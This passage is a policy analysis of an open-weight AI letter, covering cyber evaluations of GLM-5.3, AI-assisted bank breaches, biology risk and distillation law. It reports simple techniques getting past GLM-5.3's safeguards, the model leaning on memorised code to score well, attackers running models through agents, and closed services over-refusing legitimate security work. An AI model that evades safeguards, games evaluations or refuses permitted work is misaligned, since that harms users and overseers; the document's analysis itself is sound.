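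Research on unlearning partly supports both sides. Open weights helped researchers discover that a popular safeguard was unreliable. A closed developer can use that discovery to protect its existing customers, while an open-weight developer can apply it only to its next release. Openness therefore probably does more for safety research than for the safety of the model a company publishes.

Open-weight developers could reduce this disadvantage by offering a model as a service first and publishing the weights later. This gives outsiders time to find flaws while the developer can still correct them for everyone. Casper and colleagues list staged release among the methods that need more research. Moonshot did something similar with K3, but made the weights available to download only 11 days after the announcement.

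## The argument that defenders need what attackers have

Nvidia and the other signatories also argue on safety grounds that, because attackers already use advanced AI, "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities".

The argument also depends on a premise the letter leaves out. Attackers and defenders can both download an open-weight model, so publishing one improves security only if defenders gain at least as much from it as attackers do. Amodei singled out this assumption in the statement Anthropic published on 27 July. He did not accept that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers" and thought the opposite at least as likely.

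The letter's argument is much stronger when criminals can already use a model as capable as the one being published. Publishing another then gives them little, but it may give a small security team its first good tool. If criminals did not previously have access to a model that capable, both sides gain at once, and the outcome depends on which side can use the new model faster.

### What decides the balance

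Suppose an attacker and a program's maintainers discover the same flaw on the same day. The maintainers need ten days to write a fix, and users take another 30 to install it. An attacker who needs 60 days to turn the flaw into a working attack will be too late. If AI cuts the attacker's time to two days, users are at risk for 38 days. Even if AI also helps the maintainers write the fix in one day, users are still at risk for 29 days, because they still take 30 days to install it.

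Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, expected Anthropic's model to shorten the attacker's time in this way, and predicted more attacks through known flaws that users had not yet fixed. Phones and browsers usually install fixes within days, but security cameras, door controls and building systems can go without them for years. SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding* quotes a specialist who expects cheap open-weight attack tools to do the most harm to such equipment, because its owners often don't know what they have and rarely update it.

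Maintainers have an important advantage because they can search their own code before they release it. Once users install a fix, attackers can no longer use that flaw against them. If programs contain a limited number of serious flaws, better models should favor defenders in the long run. The dangerous period is when everyone can find the old flaws but few people have fixed them.

Attackers have an advantage because they need to find only one weak target. If a share *d* of organisations has poor security, an attacker who tries *n* of them at random has a probability of 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ of finding at least one weak one. In October, South Korean regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of 555 financial firms, or 23% (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). An attacker who tried ten of those firms at random would have had a 93% chance of finding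 at least one with a deficiency. Not every deficiency lets an intruder in, but AI agents make it easy to keep trying.

After the break-in, the odds can shift towards the defenders, because an intruder usually has to take several more steps to reach anything valuable and the defenders need to notice only one. If each of five steps has a 20% chance of raising an alarm, the intruder gets through unnoticed 33% of the time. If AI doubles that chance to 40%, the intruder goes unnoticed only 8% of the time. This supports the letter's point about detection, although defenders don't need a model that matches the attacker's to get this improvement.

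### What the tests of GLM-5.3 found

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, three weeks after the letter. The company writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber capability developed "faster than we expected" during the later stages of training. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's scores on tests of building exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system.

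CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had rated the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.2, released in June, as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February (CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 then did better than GLM-5.2 in the tests that CAISI ran with its British counterpart. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. The November report from the House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee cites NIST's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date.

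Researchers at Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of the company's restricted model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that both can build complete exploits without human help. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*. That gap could easily be due to chance. The models' safeguards differed much more. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never got past the Claude models' safeguards.

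Anthropic had an interest in showing that it had been right to withhold Mythos and that a competitor had been careless. But CAISI, which sells nothing, and the security firm Irregular also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular set the model 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It refused none and completed three at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

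Irregular also found a reason to distrust some scores. In a separate test, researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had apparently seen much of the original code in training, and its memory of that code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that remembers the correct version can spot a planted flaw without being equally good at finding new ones. Irregular had seen closed models rely on memory too, so this probably distorts the absolute scores more than the comparison between models.

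The House chairmen concluded that nobody could still assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. This can be reconciled with Barry's figure of six to seven months, which comes from Epoch AI's index. The index combines several tests, while Anthropic compared the models on building exploits, where GLM-5.3 had improved most. Zhipu made a model with comparable exploit-building skill available to everyone less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

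### Attacks since the letter

The House chairmen also drew on a September advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA's announcement shows that the advisory concerns Chinese companies' large-scale distillation of American models, not attacks made using open ones. The agencies accused six companies, including Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). If the accusation is right, American advances may reach attackers sooner, but that does not establish whether attackers or defenders gain more from them.

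The breaches at South Korean financial firms are more direct evidence. They came to light on 30 September, and by 14 October regulators had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records, Park reports. President Lee Jae Myung said it had become possible to hack with AI "even without specialized skills" (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). The House chairmen called the breaches an early warning.

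CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) identifies infrastructure linked to the campaign. CrowdStrike, a security company, was one of the letter's first 25 signatories. Publicly accessible files that the attacker had left on the infrastructure revealed a mixture of tools. The attacker used ARTEX, an autonomous security-testing program developed in China, with a DeepSeek model. Lee's *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in separate sessions the attacker ran GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, from Elon Musk's xAI, through Anthropic's coding software, Claude Code.

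These details weaken the case against open weights somewhat. CrowdStrike thought the attacker had probably reached the DeepSeek model through a reseller, according to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026). An attacker who rents a model gets no special benefit from others being able to download it. This attacker could have rented a closed model from a careless reseller instead. The reseller could also have cut the attacker off.

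CrowdStrike's findings also weaken a common defence of GLM-5.3. Blanco notes that on 6 October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that, more than a month after the model's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. CrowdStrike published its findings the next day. GLM-5.3 seems to have played only a supporting part in the campaign, so Lambert's observation only needs qualifying.

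The banks could have obtained the same DeepSeek and Zhipu models as the attacker, so the breaches also don't show that the banks lost because they lacked a comparable model. Given how many Korean firms had security deficiencies, ordinary precautions would probably have helped more than a stronger model.

### Flaws that defenders found with AI

Defenders have used AI to find thousands of software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Zhipu reported finding 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects with GLM-5.3 and rated 1,097 of them as medium or high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some of the flaws had been in the code for about 40 years.

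Those totals count discoveries, not repairs. A person or a reliable tool has to confirm each suspected flaw, judge how serious it is and write a fix that doesn't break anything else. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives an example in which 759 program crashes, each a possible sign of a flaw, led to nine confirmed flaws. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and a large number of unconfirmed reports could slow them down.

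Neither total depended on open weights. Glasswing's defenders used a closed model, and Zhipu reported its discoveries before releasing GLM-5.3's weights. The best evidence that powerful models help defenders therefore also suggests that a developer can provide much of that help before releasing a model's weights, or without releasing them.

After the breaches, demand deposits at the five largest Korean lenders fell by about 3% in 11 days, according to *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026). Korean banks turned to AI as well, using it to look for weaknesses in their own systems, and hired specialists.

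### When defenders need their own copy

Open weights have a clearer advantage when defenders cannot send data to another company. Korean "network separation" rules keep financial firms' internal systems apart from the internet. Lee reports that the authorities considered easing these rules after the breaches so that firms could strengthen their AI defences. A bank could run an open-weight model inside its internal network and examine its most sensitive systems without connecting them to an outside service.

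Closed services also sometimes refuse legitimate security work. A request to find a weakness in a program looks much the same whether the person intends to repair it or exploit it. *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, published in June, criticized protections so aggressive that security specialists were joking about them on launch day. It argued that programmers and security teams should be able to check new code, and decades of old code, faster than their adversaries can, and that it is dangerous to take the best capabilities away from defenders "without a good reason".

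Zhipu made a similar argument for open-source developers and smaller security teams, whom closed developers are less likely to select. It wanted them to have advanced defensive tools, Baptista and Chen report. GLM-5.3 suits them better than Kimi K3 would. It has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as K3, and a permissive open-source licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

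Developers of closed models can address some of these complaints. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive in June. But developers of closed models cannot easily help a defender whose systems must stay offline.

Attackers value privacy too. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that private models could let criminals manage teams of hacking agents through every stage of an intrusion. No provider can see the requests sent to a private copy or close the user's account. A hospital can often reach an agreement with a closed provider about its data, but a criminal can't arrange to go unmonitored. Privacy therefore helps some defenders, but it probably helps attackers more if they would otherwise have to evade a provider's monitoring.

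### Who should have had access to Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and kept it from general release. In July, Huang called for Anthropic to offer Mythos to everyone as a service because, he told Axios, "open models are available anyhow". Under his proposal, Anthropic would have kept the weights private and retained control of the model, which makes it much safer than an open release.

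His reason was premature, though, because the best open models in July did not match Mythos Preview. CAISI had placed GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out before Mythos Preview, and UK AISI counted Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. Huang's point had become much stronger by the end of August, when anyone could download GLM-5.3. Withholding Mythos Preview from ordinary customers could no longer prevent criminals from getting a comparable ability to build exploits.

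By then, the restriction had given Glasswing's defenders a lead of nearly five months. UK AISI sees such a lead as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to act before similar capabilities appear without the same safeguards. The lead is useful only if defenders fix the flaws they find and users install the fixes.

Early access for vetted defenders falls between Huang's proposal and keeping a model entirely private. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting flaws. Zhipu tried a shorter version with GLM-5.3, letting selected security partners evaluate the model before release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested the safety and security controls. Two weeks may be enough to find an obvious problem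 with safeguards, but it is far too short for maintainers to repair thousands of flaws and for users to install the fixes.

Vetting favors large companies, which are easier to vet than volunteers who maintain important programs. Axios questioned in June how much exclusion from Mythos mattered, since researchers could find many of the same flaws without it. The security firm Aisle claimed that its own agents were already beating Mythos in several tests. If they are right, excluded defenders lost less than they feared, but the restriction also did less to hold attackers back.

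Open-weight developers could give defenders a longer lead by sharing a new model with a vetted group of them several months before publishing it. The signatories could accept this without giving up their main position. But each developer would have to trust its competitors to wait as well, and everyone else would get the model later.

### Biology

The letter mentions only cybersecurity attackers, and its reasoning does not easily apply to biology. Amodei worries that biology will have "a strong attacker-defender asymmetry". In his scenario, a capable enough model helps someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, but defending against it takes years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines.

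That example partly supports him. Regulators authorised the first major vaccines in December 2020, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, so developing a defence can take less than a year. Manufacturing and distributing billions of doses took much longer, and the virus kept spreading in the meantime.

Biology looks worse for defenders than software on each of the points that decide the balance between attack and defense. Maintainers can search a program for flaws before an attacker does, but nobody can vaccinate a population in advance against every virus that someone might make. A software fix costs almost nothing to copy, whereas a vaccine needs trials, factories and clinics. An infectious disease can also spread from a single release. Giving vaccine researchers the same model as the attacker might speed up their design work, but it would not remove the delays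 in testing, making and delivering the vaccine.

Less evidence has been published on current open models in biology than in cybersecurity. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it used for comparison. The comparison measures how often the model refuses, not how much its answers would help an attacker, who would still need laboratory skills, equipment and materials. Amodei's argument depends on future models removing much of this difficulty, which he presents as a concern to be tested rather than a measured result.

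Some defences can also start before an attack. Governments can monitor sewage for new diseases, stockpile protective equipment and require companies that make DNA to screen their orders. These measures are a good reply to the idea that defence must always take years, but they support the letter's argument less, because none of them requires the public to have a model as capable as the attacker's.

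Few customers need a model with specialist knowledge of dangerous viruses, so a developer can try the data filtering described above and give vaccine researchers a separate model under supervision. Developers largely lack this option in cybersecurity, because a security team has little use for a model that knows nothing about software flaws. Someone could therefore reasonably support open release of models with strong cyber capabilities and oppose it for models with dangerous biological capabilities. The letter's request that governments avoid "premature restrictions on open models" does not distinguish between the two.

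## Distillation: an ordinary technique or misappropriation

The letter's fifth premise is about distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The signatories want policymakers to leave the technique alone. Two days before they published the letter, the White House accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Claude Fable 5.

### How distillation works

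A developer usually starts with a student that has already been through the first and most expensive stage of training, and uses the teacher to improve particular skills. The process has four steps:

1. The developer writes prompts that call for the skill it wants, such as repairing faulty code.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and stores the answers.
3. It discards bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
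4. It trains the student to make the remaining answers more likely.

In the last step, the student reads a prompt *x* and predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time. If *S* is the probability that the student gives to each token *y*ₜ of that answer, training reduces this quantity, called the loss:

text-only loss = −Σₜ log *S*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

A student that gives the teacher's next word a probability of 20% has a loss of 1.61 on that word. If training raises the probability to 60%, the loss falls to 0.51.

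Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, describes an older form of distillation, which trains the student on the teacher's probabilities for all possible outputs. If *T* is the teacher's probability for each possible token *v*, then:

full-probability loss = −Σₜ Σᵥ *T*(*v* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁) log *S*(*v* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Suppose the teacher is completing "take the tablets with" and gives "food" a probability of 70%, "water" 25% and "milk" 5%. The older method passes on all three numbers. A developer that collects only text sees one word, probably "food", and would have to repeat the prompt many times to learn the proportions. Sokhansanj saw no evidence that anyone accused of distilling closed models had obtained their full probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its probabilities directly.

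A teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and the developer then trains the student to earn better grades.

Collecting the data is cheap. At Fable 5's July prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, a developer who sent 100,000 prompts of 500 tokens each and received answers of 2,000 tokens each would pay 10.5 cents per exchange, or $10,500 in total. The same set would cost $3,150 with Kimi K3 as the teacher. The developer would still have to pay to train the student.

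### The line the signatories draw

In the text that Nvidia hosts, the signatories call distillation "a widely used technique" and contrast it with "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". They are right that it is common. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said AI companies generally distil one another's models. The American start-up Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

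The administration also accepts ordinary distillation, but Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, objects to it when it is large-scale and covert. The signatories object when it is unlawful, and they don't say whether breaking a service's terms is enough to make it so. They might object to a small American start-up that quietly trains on Claude's answers against Anthropic's terms, while Kratsios might not.

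Huang's remark to Axios that distillation is "fundamental to intelligence" is a good reason not to outlaw the technique, but it doesn't settle how a developer may obtain the answers used for training. Huang seems to agree, since he would still hold companies to their contracts.

American developers built their models largely from text that other people wrote, and critics and several lawsuits allege that they took it without consent or payment, as Johnson (2026) points out in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*. If learning from other people's published work is legitimate, closed developers need another reason why nobody may learn from their models. Their best argument is that someone who opens thousands of accounts under false names has deceived the seller, whatever they later do with the answers.

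### Which laws a distiller might break

Contract law gives developers their strongest claim, because distillation often breaches the terms a customer accepts when opening an account. The developer can close the account and sue for damages, but collecting them from a company in Beijing would be much harder.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, could support criminal charges as well as lawsuits, but only in some cases. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the law as covering people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them, not people who misuse information they are allowed to see. Breaching the terms of service is therefore generally not enough, but using a false identity to regain access after the developer has cut it off might be. Sokhansanj cites an appeals court decision upholding the convictions of people who used other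 people's credentials to reach protected records on a public state website.

A trade secrets claim would be weaker because anyone with an account can get ordinary answers, which makes them hard to call secret. The closest precedent is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, in which a court let a claim proceed over the mass copying of online insurance quotes. But that case involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code.

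Sokhansanj thought a claim would be stronger if distillers had obtained a model's hidden reasoning, but in July he saw no evidence that they had. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic alleged roughly this kind of attempt in October, reporting that large numbers of requests were being used to extract Claude's reasoning. If some of those attempts succeeded, the trade secrets argument is stronger than it was in July.

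Copyright is the least promising ground for a legal claim against distillation. It protects a model's software code, which distillation does not copy. It generally does not protect the model's answers, because they have no human author. The leading American developers haven't claimed that distillation infringes their patents.

Treasury Secretary Bessent's phrase "IP theft" is therefore a poor fit for current law. Distillers most clearly break the law when they lie to get access or evade a block. If "unlawful" is read strictly, the signatories condemn that conduct and perhaps breach of contract, but not the training itself.

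### The allegations and the evidence

American developers made the most detailed accusations. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House China committee that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to extract its models' abilities, according to Mahmood's testimony, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026). OpenAI said the companies also used its models to filter training data and to stand in for human feedback. Later that month, Anthropic accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It later separately accused Alibaba.

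The table gives Anthropic's counts of exchanges, as Sokhansanj and Johnson report them, and what that many exchanges would cost under the assumptions above. The real costs were probably different because the three companies named in February were using earlier versions of Claude.

| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Cost at Fable 5's July prices |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | $16,000 |
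| Moonshot | 3.4 million | $357,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | $1.4 million |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | $3.0 million |

Anthropic says the Alibaba campaign used 25,000 accounts over six weeks. That is about 27 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily reach. An AI developer can recognise such a campaign only by noticing that many accounts behave alike, and outsiders can't check the finding because they don't have the logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns, which makes it more credible that they happen, although both companies are competitors too.

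The government's statements give less detail. On 23 April, Kratsios published a memorandum saying the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by entities based mainly in China, Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports. The memorandum said the resulting models do not match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). ASIS International reports that the models could still appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, and that distillers could strip out security protections.

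On 22 July, Kratsios made the charge specific, writing that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, using an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. Johnson notes that Kratsios didn't explain how the government knew this.

Bessent had offered different evidence the day before, saying that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, according to MeriTalk. He may have meant a faint statistical pattern that a developer builds into its model's answers, which another model may pick up if it trains on enough of them. That would be strong evidence if the government published the test. Bessent may instead have meant that some Chinese models identify themselves as American ones. Mahmood told Congress that DeepSeek's V3 often called itself ChatGPT. This is much weaker evidence, because a developer can accidentally collect some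 of the large amount of ChatGPT text on the web.

The House China committee had already concluded in April 2025 that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek used unlawful distillation to create its R1 model. According to PixelMind AI, the committee's later report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, describes distillation alongside chip smuggling and industrial espionage.

Chinese researchers' own publications are the best evidence from outside the American companies and government. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a Reuters review published by Deccan Chronicle, examined more than 300 papers, patents, job notices and other documents and found Chinese organisations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, published by MyJoyOnline, found military researchers also using output from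 OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The military papers mostly describe small, specialised models. Together, these documents establish that the practice is common in China, but not how Moonshot trained K3.

Moonshot did not answer Johnson's request for comment before his article appeared. China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). The ministry said the accusations lacked evidence and legal backing and were a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also cited "large U.S. multinationals" that had called distillation widely used, apparently referring to the letter published three days earlier.

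The ministry is right that Kratsios published no evidence, and Thinking Machines is an example of the American practice the ministry described. But Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so Thinking Machines did not need false accounts to use it.

The ministry also argued that Chinese models had appeared too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. Moonshot did have little time with Fable 5, which Anthropic had to switch off for much of June. This is a reasonable argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers, but it is less convincing if Moonshot used them only in the last stage of training, which takes much less time.

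### How much distillation contributes to Chinese models

Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, gave the highest estimate. He told Congress that Chinese AI development is "largely founded" on distillation. He thinks this explains why Chinese models stay a few months behind American ones, since a student model has to come after its teacher. He also conceded that the effect is hard to estimate. The lag could have other causes, such as China's shortage of chips. It also varies. In Raschka's figures, the three Chinese models were between 64 and 130 days behind when they came out.

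Amodei makes a more limited claim in his July statement for Anthropic. He says distillation needs much less computing power than training from scratch, so China can build better models than its chips would otherwise allow and "partially evade chip bans". He thinks distillation can bring China within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it.

Sokhansanj doubts that anyone knows enough to say. He points out that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges in Anthropic's count, yet its models are among China's most powerful. MiniMax had 87 times as many, so it should be well ahead if the number of exchanges mattered most. However, Anthropic counted only the use of Claude that it detected, and OpenAI says DeepSeek also drew on OpenAI's models. The comparison is a good argument against judging distillation by the number of exchanges, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek gained little.

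Estimates of distillation's importance differ partly because some people look at its share of the training data and others look at the time or computing power it saves. At 2,000 tokens per answer, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would supply 6.8 billion tokens. Developers train leading models on trillions, so this would be well under 1% of the data. But a developer can use those answers at the end of training, when a fairly small number of good examples can change a model's behaviour considerably.

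Some evidence from November supports the second view. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but delayed it, partly because safeguards against distillation were becoming more effective, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The delay indicates what happens when a developer loses some of its access to a teacher model. However, the account comes from one unnamed person, and other problems contributed. Zhipu still released GLM-5.4, a smaller model, on 23 November.

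An evaluator could measure the effect of distillation by training two copies of the same model, one with a teacher's answers and one without, and comparing the results. Sokhansanj suggests that CAISI study whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities and whether existing open-weight models could provide the same help. The second question matters for policy because if Chinese developers could learn nearly as much from an open model, blocking their access to Claude would slow them down much less.

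On the evidence so far, distillation probably helps Chinese developers catch up faster. Nobody has published enough to say how much of K3's ability came from it.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April. The bill targets "model extraction attacks", which it defines as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to develop or improve another model. In the version they introduced, any one of three things turns such querying into an attack:

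- It gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic limits.
- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
- It breaks terms of service that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to train another model.

Officials could infer the purpose of the querying from its volume and pattern, coordination between accounts, or its timing relative to another model's development. Training that complies with the owner's terms is exempt.

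The government would have 180 days to identify the foreign organisations responsible and the foreign brokers that sell access to accounts. It would then publish the attackers' names, and the president could impose sanctions on them. Officials from several departments would also have to vote on whether to add attackers to the Entity List. As introduced, the bill required this vote only for attacks that occurred after the government finished its first assessment. Moonshot's alleged distillation of Fable would therefore not have triggered a vote, although the president could still have imposed sanctions for it.

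The bill covers any foreign developer that carries out an attack, so a French company could end up on the list but an American company that did the same could not.

The third item in the definition is the most contentious because it would let closed developers decide, through their own contracts, what can lead to federal sanctions. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but objects that these contract terms vary between companies, change often and forbid some harmless conduct. She would limit the item to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. She also wants a public summary of the evidence against each listed organisation, and explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and security testing.

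Her first change would fix the bill's main weakness, and it matches what current law treats most seriously. It would also bring the bill closer to the signatories' position, because a researcher who broke a contract without deceiving anyone would no longer face sanctions.

Just Security sees the discretion over sanctions as an advantage because the president could withhold them in exchange for a promise to stop. A public government assessment would also make the debate depend less on what the affected companies disclose.

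The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it 43–0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which lists the full House vote as pending. Hansen was still urging the bill's passage on 15 November in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026).

Other remedies would not involve punishment. A bipartisan bill from October would have NIST develop guidance on countering distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Closed developers could also warn one another about fraudulent accounts, but they share little now because they are unsure what antitrust law allows. Just Security recommends that the government clarify this. Axios reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman called distillation "definitely a technical issue", and developers can also detect suspicious use,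 close accounts and reveal less of a model's reasoning.

### Where Anthropic and the signatories still differ

Amodei wrote that the signatories' "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" were the same measure he had proposed. He and the signatories agree that the government should leave ordinary distillation alone and that a ban on open weights is the wrong response.

The signatories treat improper distillation as a legal and commercial dispute over value taken from closed models, while Amodei sees it mainly as a national security problem because it helps an authoritarian state get more out of its limited supply of chips. If a Chinese company bought a million answers through a reseller without breaking any law, the signatories would have no stated objection. Amodei probably would object, since China would save just as much computing power. His position therefore points towards new restrictions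 on who may use American models, whereas better enforcement of existing law could satisfy the signatories.

A measure aimed at distillation could also restrict open weights in practice. Sanctions on Moonshot over Fable, for example, would force larger American hosts to drop K3, and their customers would lose access to it even if they had nothing to do with its training. Amodei says the state behind a distilled model is far more relevant than whether its weights are open, and he sees no security benefit in stopping American businesses from using Chinese models. The signatories ask for targeted measures but don't say whether a measure that removed K3 from American hosts would count as targeted.

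## When a restriction is premature: Anthropic's case for testing before release

The signatories don't define "targeted" or "premature", although their main request depends on the word "premature". They come closest to defining it in the paragraph before that request, where they write that openness allows for testing and for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". Read literally, this makes a restriction premature until the harm it addresses has happened. Anthropic would instead test the most capable models for dangerous abilities before release, whether or not anyone has misused them.

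The two positions may be closer than they look. The signatories mention red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, in the same sentence. Signatories who accept a test break-in to a practice network as a demonstration of harm could support a testing rule. But "real" harm usually means harm that somebody has suffered, so some signatories might not accept a test as enough.

### A dangerous model that nobody has misused

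GLM-5.3 illustrates the difference between waiting for demonstrated harm and testing before release. When Zhipu published the weights in late August, it knew from its own tests that the model had become much better at building exploits, but nobody had publicly linked it to an attack. CrowdStrike reported the first such link on 7 October, though the model seemed to have played a minor part. A government that waited for demonstrated harm would have had no reason to act for about six weeks, and by then anyone could have downloaded the weights. If testing before release had been required, evaluators would have examined the model in August, while Zhipu could still strengthen its safeguards or hold the weights back.

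Waiting for harm before restricting a model works much better if the model is closed. Suppose a model gives attackers an advantage for 24 months, until defenders catch up, and the first serious attack is discovered after two months. The operator of a closed model can switch it off and prevent the remaining 22 months of damage. If the model is open, hosts can stop offering it, but attackers can keep using the copies they already have.

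Testing also makes legitimate users wait for every model, including the harmless ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a test takes a month, 1% of models are dangerous, and the test catches half of those. It then prevents one disaster for every 200 months of waiting, so it is worthwhile only if a disaster does more harm than a typical model does good in 200 months. A pandemic would easily do that much harm, but a series of break-ins at small companies might not, so someone might want compulsory tests for biology and doubt their value for cybersecurity.

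Amodei himself once thought binding rules were premature. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, so Anthropic supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures. He changed his mind in 2026, mainly because of what Claude Mythos Preview could do to computer security. He still thinks it is too early for the much harsher controls that might suit a technology as dangerous as nuclear material.

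On this view, a restriction is premature until someone knows what to test for. A government can apply that standard before an attack, which makes it more useful than the letter's standard. But it supports compulsory tests most clearly in cybersecurity, where evaluators have good measurements. Amodei thinks attackers would have the greatest advantage in biology, though he wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow".

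Closed models can also provide advance warning about open ones. UK AISI found that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder. A worrying result from a closed model therefore still gives regulators a few months to prepare before open models catch up.

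### Amodei's statement of 27 July

Critics had accused Anthropic of seeking a ban on open weights to keep out cheaper rivals. In the statement Anthropic published, Amodei denied that the company had ever called for such a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", since they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He considers open weights irrelevant to this danger, because the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry.

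His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Open-weight models can increase these dangers because developers cannot easily monitor or recall them. Yet he thinks banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing to reduce these dangers, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

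He supports three measures:

- **Chip controls.** The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop the smuggling of chips. This addresses the first danger directly. It also reduces the second by making it harder to train models beyond the reach of American law.
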